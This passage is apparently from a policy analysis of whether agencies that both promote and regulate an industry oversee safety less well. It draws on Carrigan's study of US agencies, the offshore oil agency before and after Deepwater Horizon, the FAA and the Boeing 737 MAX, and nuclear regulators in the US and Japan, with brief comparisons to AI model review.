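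An inspector who goes easy on a friend's company breaks the rules and may go to prison, whereas a reviewer who hurries a priority project is carrying out government policy, and one who objects looks obstructive. Secrecy also limits how many companies can benefit from private ties, while an official scheme can cover a whole industry, as the shortened review period for US frontier models did.

An official bargain may also bring the public a plant or a cheaper drug, while a private tie mainly benefits the company and the politician. A somewhat higher accident rate would therefore be less damning for a rewarded product than for a connected company. Even for private ties, Fisman and Wang avoid claims about overall welfare, which would require weighing a much broader range of costs and benefits.

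Comparisons between politically connected firms and others will rarely be possible for AI. Heitz and colleagues needed thousands of company-years of data to detect a 4.4% difference in fines, and only three companies lead frontier AI development in the United States. China's filing system is large enough for such a comparison, and figures on how many rounds of review each service needed would let researchers compare developers run by former officials with the rest.

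In Fisman and Wang's data, a connected company seems to have lost its protection once a worker died. Protection might last longer under an official reward scheme, because a government finds it harder to withdraw a reward than to distance itself from a former mayor.

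## Do agencies that both promote and regulate an industry perform worse?

On average they do, at least in the United States, where federal agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point performance scale than agencies that did not. But the scale measures how well agencies met their own goals, not safety, and conflict between those goals seems to explain only part of the gap. The best-known American example is the agency that leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The government then split up the agency, blaming its conflicting missions, but recombined leasing and safety regulation in July 2026.

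### How 144 agencies scored

The main evidence comes from *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017. Carrigan used ratings from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 on its purpose, planning, management and results. He used only the results mark, because the others measure whether a programme is well set up to succeed, not whether it does. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's marks, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

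The budget office also labelled programmes by type, such as regulation, research or grants. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored 24% lower than pure regulators. (The Cato Institute's review of the book gives the gap as 32%, but that is how much higher the pure regulators scored.) They also scored 9 points lower than all other agencies combined. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 60 if mixing made no difference. After Carrigan adjusted for agencies' budgets and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

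The scores have weaknesses as evidence about safety. The White House was grading its own programmes, and agencies that experts considered conservative scored higher under a Republican president. A difference in leaning about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with 11 more points, which is more than the gap between mixed agencies and the rest. Carrigan's adjustment should remove most of that bias from the comparison, but the pattern suggests that the graders' preferences affected the scores.

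A high score also means only that a programme met its goals. A drilling regulator that met its goal of processing permits on time could score well even if the rigs were dangerous. The Cato Institute's review argues, conversely, that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while destroying an industry.

The small number of pure regulators is a bigger limitation. There are only 11, and with scores this spread out, their average is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Carrigan's main estimate therefore compares the 38 mixed agencies with all 106 others, 95 of which do not regulate anything. It shows that mixed agencies do worse than the typical agency, but it is weaker evidence that a regulator would improve if it lost its other duties.

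Those other duties also might not involve promoting an industry, since they could be research or buying equipment. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), a later article, comes closer to the question. It found that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, which leaves staff less sure of the agency's priorities. The US Commerce Department has to both support and restrain AI developers.

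### Why conflicting goals explain only part of the gap

The usual explanation for poor performance at mixed agencies is that staff do not know which of their conflicting goals matters most, so the agency neglects one of them. In the dissertation, Carrigan tested the first half of this idea with official surveys from 2006 and 2008, each completed by more than 200,000 federal employees. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they understood how their job served the agency's aims, against 32% elsewhere. Agencies where more people strongly agreed also had better results.

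But adjusting for differences in clarity reduced the gap only from 9.5 points to 8.2, or by about 14%. Clarity could explain more of the gap than this, because one survey question is a crude measure, although the gap was still between 7.7 and 8.7 points when Carrigan measured clarity in two other ways.

He found even less support for the second half of the idea. If mixed agencies sacrificed regulation to their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse than their other programmes. Instead, the two did about equally badly, scoring 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. This is good evidence against neglect, although an agency that had quietly lowered its ambitions as a regulator could still meet its regulatory goals.

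Agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other work did not score significantly lower than the rest. Of the six other combinations Carrigan tested, only those that included direct government services scored significantly lower.

Carrigan's own explanation starts from the idea that two goals can conflict even though the tasks behind them depend on each other. An environmental study of the seabed, for example, can help officials decide both which areas to lease and how to regulate drilling there. This is a reason to give both jobs to one agency, as the theory of grouped tasks predicts. The agency then has to choose how closely its divisions should work together. They may fail to share information if they are kept apart, but one goal may crowd out the other if they work closely.

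On this account, mixed agencies perform worse partly because their work is harder to coordinate, and splitting them up would not remove that difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but Carrigan had no measure of coordination for the 144 agencies, and his evidence for it comes from the history of one agency.

### The agency that leased the seabed

Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore oil leases, and the US Geological Survey supervised them and collected the government's royalties. The two agencies argued over who was responsible for what, and applications piled up. A commission traced lost revenue to the Geological Survey, whose staff were mostly scientists and were poor at collecting money and preventing oil theft. Interior Secretary James Watt responded by moving all the offshore work, along with royalty collection for onshore leases, into a new Minerals Management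 Service (MMS).

| Period | Leasing | Safety | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | Bureau of Land Management | Geological Survey | Geological Survey |
| 1982–2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| From 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| From July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

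MMS kept its revenue staff far from its offshore staff. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget employees worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, compared with 5% and 69% of its engineers and investigators. Leasing and safety staff, by contrast, worked closely together in one division.

Carrigan doubts that the need to collect royalties made MMS a lax regulator. A 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the offshore staff did not even pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed to check companies' payments. Inspectors who were bending the rules to raise revenue would presumably have shared them. The agency's revenue side was also the part that attracted criticism. Between 1986 and 2009, GAO published 34 reports mainly about revenue and seven mainly about offshore energy.

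Critics have also pointed out that, from the 1990s, Congress let MMS keep some of the rent that oil companies paid for their leases. Carrigan convincingly replies that the rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving a well would eventually have reduced it, and that Congress capped the amount in advance.

The budget figures are harder to reconcile with his view. From 1983 to 1997, funding for offshore regulation fell by 24% after inflation. The offshore division shrank from almost 1,100 employees to 853, while the revenue division grew from 466 to 691. In years when a House committee questioned MMS about its revenue problems, and in the years that followed, the revenue division's budget grew about $9.8 million a year more, relative to the offshore division's, than at other times.

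Carrigan treats this as a sign that Congress, not internal conflict, set the agency's priorities. But because both divisions drew on one agency's budget, Congress could fix the revenue problem by shifting money away from safety, even if no inspector intended it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict much the same, since missing royalties are easier to count than prevented accidents. By 2009 the regulatory budget had recovered to roughly its 1983 level, but companies were drilling in much deeper water.

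**Leasing and safety.** Nothing comparable separated the people who leased the seabed from those who regulated drilling on it. Carrigan accepts that this allowed development to crowd out safety, but argues that it did so because politicians and the public pressed for more domestic oil from the mid-1990s. The Cato Institute's review adds that Congress had nearly abolished MMS a little over a decade after its creation, and that a 1995 law on deepwater royalties then gave it a mission to increase leasing. MMS therefore had good reason to show Congress results.

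There were signs that the pressure affected MMS's work. The agency invited the industry to help write standards for offshore operations, and some of its scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks. Oil spills nevertheless stayed at historically low levels until 2010. Carrigan does not take that as proof of good regulation, because a low rate of small accidents can hide the risk of a rare and very large one.

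### Two explanations of Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. On 19 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he was breaking up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". President Obama spoke of a "scandalously close relationship" between the agency and the companies it regulated.

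Salazar acted before anyone had finished investigating. A national commission reported in 2011 that having leasing and safety regulation in one agency created dangerous conflicts of interest, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that Carrigan agrees MMS's failings contributed to the disaster. He disputes how much of the blame belongs to the agency's structure.

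The scandals at MMS illustrate the disagreement. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees who handled royalties had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan points out that these people worked on revenue, far from the inspectors. But in May 2010 the inspector general reported that staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five offices that oversaw drilling in the Gulf, had accepted meals, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips, although this had stopped by 2007.

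The Lake Charles report weakens Carrigan's argument that the worst behaviour was on the revenue side, but it gives little support to Salazar's diagnosis either. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Moving the leasing staff to another agency would not have changed those ties.

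On revenue, Carrigan makes the stronger argument about inspectors' motives, but his advantage is smaller on money. On leasing, the two explanations are closer than they look. Politicians wanted more drilling, and MMS's leasing and safety staff already worked side by side. His evidence cannot show whether a separate safety agency would have resisted the same pressure, because none existed at the time to compare with MMS.

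### What changed after the break-up

The revenue office became independent in October 2010 with little trouble, because it already worked largely on its own. Separating leasing from safety took another year. In its plan, the Interior Department described their functions as "tightly interconnected" and said the two new bureaus would still have to coordinate closely, which supports Carrigan's point about tasks.

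According to the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that later abolished the safety bureau, officials carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. That is about nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures. The order doesn't show whether separation made drilling safer, because it gives no inspection figure from before 2010 and no accident or injury rates from before or after the split.

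Oversight of preparations for oil spills has weakened. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) found that the bureau had carried out fewer exercises and equipment checks since 2019. The bureau met its annual target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Officials' reasons included fewer staff, different priorities and fewer spill plans to oversee. Having fewer plans would justify some reduction, but not missing targets that the bureau had already lowered.

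The rules on spill plans date from 1997. The bureau began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011, and a proposal that would have included lessons from Deepwater Horizon was still stalled inside the Interior Department in May 2026. The separation had created a bureau for safety, but it still needed the department's approval to change its rules.

### The merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that combined leasing and safety again, in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays separate, as revenue collection already was within MMS, but the goals of leasing and safety were more likely to interfere with each other.

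The Interior Department argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and made it harder to move staff where they were needed. Carrigan's history makes that believable, since he warned that a split would bring back the coordination problems from before 1982. But the order gives no estimate of the costs or delays.

It also argues that the disaster resulted mainly from failures by companies rather than from how MMS was organised. Even if that is right, MMS's organisation may still have mattered, because a safety regulator's job is to catch companies' failures. A better argument is that the merged agency starts with stronger rules than MMS had, because the stricter rules adopted since 2010 remain in force, including those on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

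Officials can change those rules, though, and the order says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. On 3 August the department proposed easing requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, reports that this was the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements there. The first came while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus, so a separate safety bureau did not stop the administration from trying. This gives some support to Carrigan's emphasis on politics.

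Critics still think the separation was worth keeping. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democrats in Congress have asked GAO to examine whether it removes the "firewall" between development and safety. They also object that the administration wants to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20% while adding offshore mineral leasing to the new agency's duties (Rep. Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

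The new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was due to leave in early September for the oilfield services company Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). One official's career move is weak evidence about how carefully inspectors check rigs, but it matters more after the merger because one person now oversees both leasing and inspections.

Burgum's order gives the director nine months to set out who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. The most useful comparison would cover inspections, penalties, and staff time per permit before and after the merger. If the 20% staff cut goes ahead at the same time, it will be hard to tell how much of any decline in oversight the merger caused.

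## What happened when aviation and nuclear regulators also promoted their industries?

Legislators separated safety regulation from industry promotion for US nuclear power in 1974, US aviation in 1996 and Japanese nuclear power in 2012. The two American reforms did not prevent serious failures of scrutiny. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down less than five years after Congress split the US nuclear agency, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice more than two decades after Congress rewrote the aviation agency's mandate. Pressure still reached reviewers through budgets, staffing and their own managers. Since 2024, the US has put promotional aims back into nuclear licensing, partly because it wants electricity for AI.

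### The FAA's duty to promote air travel

When Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, it told the agency's head to foster both the growth and the safety of civil aviation. Safety often helps the industry grow, since people who think flying is dangerous buy fewer tickets. But the two goals conflict when a safety measure costs airlines money now to guard against an accident that may never happen.

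A crash at ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, made this conflict a public issue. On 11 May 1996 one of its planes caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, into the cargo hold without safety caps. Federal accident investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988, the investigators had urged the FAA to require smoke detection and fire suppression in holds of this type, but the FAA declined because it thought the benefit too small for the cost.

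In February 1996, before the crash, one FAA office drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence. The FAA put ValuJet under extra inspection instead and let it keep flying. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that the airline was safe, but five weeks later the FAA got it to stop flying. Peña then asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only primary mission.

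In October 1996, Congress changed the FAA's duties in a section headed "elimination of dual mandate", but it only partly removed the dual mandate. The law made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and replaced the FAA's duty to encourage air commerce with a duty to encourage its safety. The FAA still had to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, so Biber could still cite it in 2009 as an agency with two goals. The legislators who settled the final text said they did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. They wanted to correct a public impression that it had a conflict of interest.

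ValuJet is weak evidence that the promotional duty caused lax oversight. A regulator without that duty might also have rejected fire suppression as too expensive, because US agencies routinely weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. The delay in acting on the memo is stronger evidence, but agencies also hesitate to shut down a company when the evidence against it is incomplete.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

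The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking for more than 50 years. Aviation authorities elsewhere do the same, because the engineers who build an aircraft know it best and regulators have limited staff. In 2005 the FAA set up the current American version of delegated certification, which it calls Organization Designation Authorization. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, explains the system. It works roughly as follows:

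1. The FAA authorises a company to act for it, and the company sets up a unit of its own employees to do so.
2. The FAA decides which certification tasks to hand over. It is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep those that are new or critical to safety.
3. The company tests the design to show that it meets the rules. Authorised representatives, who work for the company but act for the FAA, check the results.
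4. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA can let the company's unit issue that too.

In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. In 2013 the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

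Delegating a high share of tasks isn't necessarily dangerous, since most of an aircraft's parts are familiar. The House investigators objected that the FAA had handed over some tasks it should have kept.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

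The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 without treating MCAS as critical to safety. According to minutes from June 2013, Boeing's employees feared that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

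#### Competitive pressure

The House investigators traced much of this to competition with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing sold the MAX as a plane that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training, so classifying MCAS as a new function could have been very expensive.

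Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests in 2012, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The head of the MAX programme told investigators that the clock was meant to generate excitement but also to remind staff of the schedule, and that the team was expected to be thorough. In 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory asked to halt production because of safety concerns. He testified that the programme's general manager replied that the military, which would stop in such a situation, "is not a profit-making organization".

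The representatives authorised to act for the FAA also came under pressure. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is strong evidence because Boeing collected it itself, two years before the first crash. Representatives also did not pass on several warnings, including that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds, but Boeing was not required to report that test.

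#### How much of the failure was the FAA's?

Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the outcome as regulatory capture, but some of their evidence points to deception instead. In January 2021, Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on training, leaving it unaware of a redesign in the MAX. Capture better describes the FAA managers who, without being deceived, overruled their own experts on a rudder cable in the MAX and lightning protection in another Boeing jet, the 787. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system in the MAX after the company argued that it would be impractical and expensive.

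In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety. The survey followed two disasters that had embarrassed the agency, which may have made the answers more negative, but 54% also had a more specific complaint, that the FAA was delegating inappropriately.

The House report is a partisan document, and Republicans on the committee called it that, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective overall. But many of the House findings rest on Boeing's own emails and minutes, whose contents don't depend on the politics of whoever quotes them.

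The MAX case shows that changing a mandate may do little if other pressures remain. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to put safety first, but in 2012 it also told the agency to work with industry to streamline certification. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an effective way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegated work. The FAA's penalties were also too small to matter much. Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 to settle a long list of safety cases, after making more than $80 billion in gross profits over the preceding years.

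The 737 MAX is weaker evidence about bundling approvals with investment, because no government offered the plane's approval in exchange for investment and the pressure came mostly from Boeing's rivalry with Airbus. It is better evidence of how hard it is to withdraw an approval. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX only once China, the EU and Canada had done so.

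### Returning work to Boeing

The FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It has since relaxed both restrictions.

| Date | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
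| September 2025 | Boeing may issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA | A review of production quality; inspectors would have more time for the assembly lines |
| October 2025 | Monthly limit rises from 38 to 42 | Inspectors' reviews of the production lines |
| May 2026 | Monthly limit rises to 47 | Inspectors' reviews of the production lines |
| July 2026 | Boeing may issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft | Eight months of comparable findings by Boeing and the FAA |
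| August 2026 | Approval of the smaller MAX 7 | Almost a decade of review |

The decision on certificates is better justified. The FAA (2025) split the work with Boeing's staff by week, which amounted to a small experiment, since the same factories produced the same models and only the certifier changed. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, the findings should have differed between weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the findings were comparable. However, Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching them closely, and because the agency gave no figures, outsiders can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

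These certificates are also the last step in production and have little to do with design. An inspector who checked every MAX as it left the factory would have found that MCAS was installed as the approved design required. The FAA seems to have become stricter about design. In its statement on the MAX 7 (2026), the FAA says it carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas.

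The FAA has published less about the production limits. Yamat and Funk (2025) and AviationPros both report that it cited "extensive reviews" by its inspectors, but neither gives defect rates. Still, officials did not simply follow Boeing's timetable. In 2025 the Department of Transportation promised to keep the limit until Boeing met its safety and quality targets. American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate* (2025) reports that in June the FAA's acting head contradicted Boeing's chief executive, who had predicted an early increase. The increase came four months later. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the new FAA head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters the aim was to be "more collaborative" without softening the requirements.

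### Aircraft approvals and trade deals

The US government helps sell Boeing's aircraft. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2025) has an advocacy centre that leads government-wide campaigns to win such sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the signing when Korean Air agreed to buy up to 50 large Boeing jets, according to the department's *Secretary Lutnick Announces New Commercial Agreement Between Korean Air, Boeing and GE*. In July 2026 Trump ordered trade talks to protect the US aircraft industry from the effects of imports (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

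An export deal gives a government a reason to want faster production. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy acknowledged in 2025 that President Trump wanted to loosen the limits on Boeing "when it's appropriate" but did not want to take risks with passengers, according to Asianet Newsable. AirlineGeeks' *Boeing CEO* covers both the production increase to 47 aircraft a month and a Chinese commitment, made around the same time, to buy 200 aircraft from Boeing. No public evidence connects the two beyond their timing. When the largest 737 MAX model, the MAX 10, won approval in October 2026, Duffy presented the certificate to Boeing's engineers at their factory, as a photograph with the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) shows. The ceremony is not evidence of how rigorous the review was.

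The clearest link between certification and trade involves Canada. On 29 January 2026, Trump threatened to impose a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft and withdraw US certification from new ones until Canada approved four jets made by the American company Gulfstream, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). He made the threat to win approval for the Gulfstream jets, not because of safety concerns about the Canadian aircraft.

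The FAA backed Trump's criticism of Canada. Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) reports that Bedford asked for a "level playing field" and questioned whether other countries put as much effort into certifying American products as the FAA put into certifying theirs. That could be a fair complaint about a slow foreign regulator. Canada's transport minister replied that he does not interfere in certification (Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). On 23 February, 25 days after the threat, his department's regulator certified the last two Gulfstream models. Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) notes that this let the White House claim a win. The review may have been nearly finished before the threat. Outsiders would need to know which tests were still outstanding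 in January to find out whether Canada cut it short.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954, US law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing a commercial nuclear industry and regulating its safety. The commission paid for reactor research, encouraged electricity companies to build plants, and then decided whether those plants were safe enough to license.

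The most damaging dispute concerned emergency core cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. That system became more important as companies ordered much larger reactors in the 1960s. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

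The AEC argued that the model was too small and too unlike a real reactor to settle the matter, and it issued interim standards in June 1971. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, so the commission held public hearings from January 1972 to mid-1973. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the standards. The final rules were somewhat stricter, lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

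The AEC division responsible for reactor safety research also developed the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Its managers gave the breeder priority, including in funding, while questions about existing reactors went unanswered. A larger test facility planned in the 1960s did not run its first test with a nuclear core until December 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted, so the AEC may have been right about the cooling system. But it had licensed reactors for years without the experiment that would have shown this, which is consistent with Stephenson's work on officials' incentives to gather information.

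Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in January 1975, while research and promotion went to a separate body that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory side and brought their habits with them.

In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still showed some of the promotional attitude of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It also found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected smaller failures, which were more likely. Splitting the AEC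 had removed the conflict from the law and given later reformers an agency they could strengthen, but it had not changed the staff or the risks they were used to considering.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the safety agency and the rest of the ministry, so a strict inspector might later work for colleagues whose projects he had delayed. According to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book, criticism of NISA after Fukushima resembled the criticism of the US offshore oil agency.

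On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission of inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,000 people. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

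Its most serious finding was that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's site could cut off all power, and that NISA had not made the company act. Earlier, another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered requiring plants to prepare for a long power cut, and had asked the electricity companies to help write the reasons for not requiring this. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, this is some of the best evidence of capture in any of these cases, because there is a record of the industry shaping a specific decision against the public's interest.

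The commission also blamed a lack of expertise. NISA's staff knew less than the companies they oversaw and depended on them for information. Such an agency would probably have been weak even in a ministry that did not promote nuclear power. The commission therefore warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority introduced much stricter standards and applied them to existing plants.

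In November 2024 the new regulator rejected an application to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first formal refusal under the new standards, which it had adopted more than a decade earlier. Long reviews that keep a reactor shut may have had much the same effect as refusals.

Pressure on the authority has returned, though. In 2023 the government changed the law to let reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down, and it gave the economy ministry the decision on extensions. The authority still checks the safety of ageing reactors. Its commissioners approved their part of the change by four to one, an unusual split. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against it, argued that no new scientific finding justified it. Another member voted in favour but complained that the commissioners had been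 working to a deadline set by others.

### Promotion returns to US nuclear licensing

Many people in the nuclear industry think the NRC has been far too cautious. Only a few new reactors have won approval and started operating since 1978, while older coal and gas plants, whose air pollution kills people, kept running. Congress largely accepted this criticism in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024.

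The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut fees for advanced reactor developers and let the commission hire specialists faster and pay them more. The hiring changes could strengthen scrutiny, because a regulator with more experts can be both quicker and more careful. The act also authorised prizes that refund the fees paid by the first companies to obtain licences for certain kinds of advanced reactor. These prizes resemble the Chinese cities' payments for AI filings, although they depend on Congress providing the money.

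#### The order of May 2025

Trump went further on 23 May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One of them, Executive Order 14300, requires the NRC to:

- decide on applications to build and run a new reactor within 18 months, and on extensions for existing reactors within a year, with limits on the fees it can charge to enforce this;
- weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors;
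- reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk;
- reduce its staff, although licensing teams for new reactors may grow.

The order justifies this partly by the electricity that AI and other energy-intensive industries need. The second item makes industrial benefit a factor in the safety decision, which lowers the approval threshold, although the order at least does this openly.

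A deadline does not necessarily reduce scrutiny. The NRC approved NuScale's enlarged reactor design six days after the order, but the review had begun long before the order and took less than two years. The commission's safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, finished in December 2025, took about 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled. Both cases suggest the commission could work faster, but they don't show how it would treat a weaker application at the 18-month deadline.

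#### The Energy Department's reactors

Another of the orders directed the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal that each would reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. The department authorises these projects itself, so they do not need an NRC licence. This means the successor to the AEC's promotional side is again approving the safety of some reactors.

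The department met the target, which Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) call "self-set" in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*. Four reactors had reached criticality by the deadline:

| Order | Developer | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First | Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 |
| Second | Valar Atomics | Ward 250 |
| Third | Deployable Energy | Unity |
| Fourth | Aalo Atomics | Aalo-X |

The Department of Energy describes the Antares test, at its Idaho laboratory, as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. Valar's and Aalo's tests were of the same kind, according to the department's announcements on Valar (2026) and Aalo (2026). Aalo finished on 4 July, the deadline. The department had picked 11 projects in August 2025, so most of them missed the deadline. This is slight evidence against the fear that officials would approve anything to meet it, though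 the other projects may not have been ready.

A reactor running at zero power builds up little radioactive waste and needs little cooling, so a light review can be reasonable for such a test. But a successful test provides little evidence about whether the reactor would be safe at full power, because it barely tests whether the core could be cooled after an accident, the question that divided the AEC.

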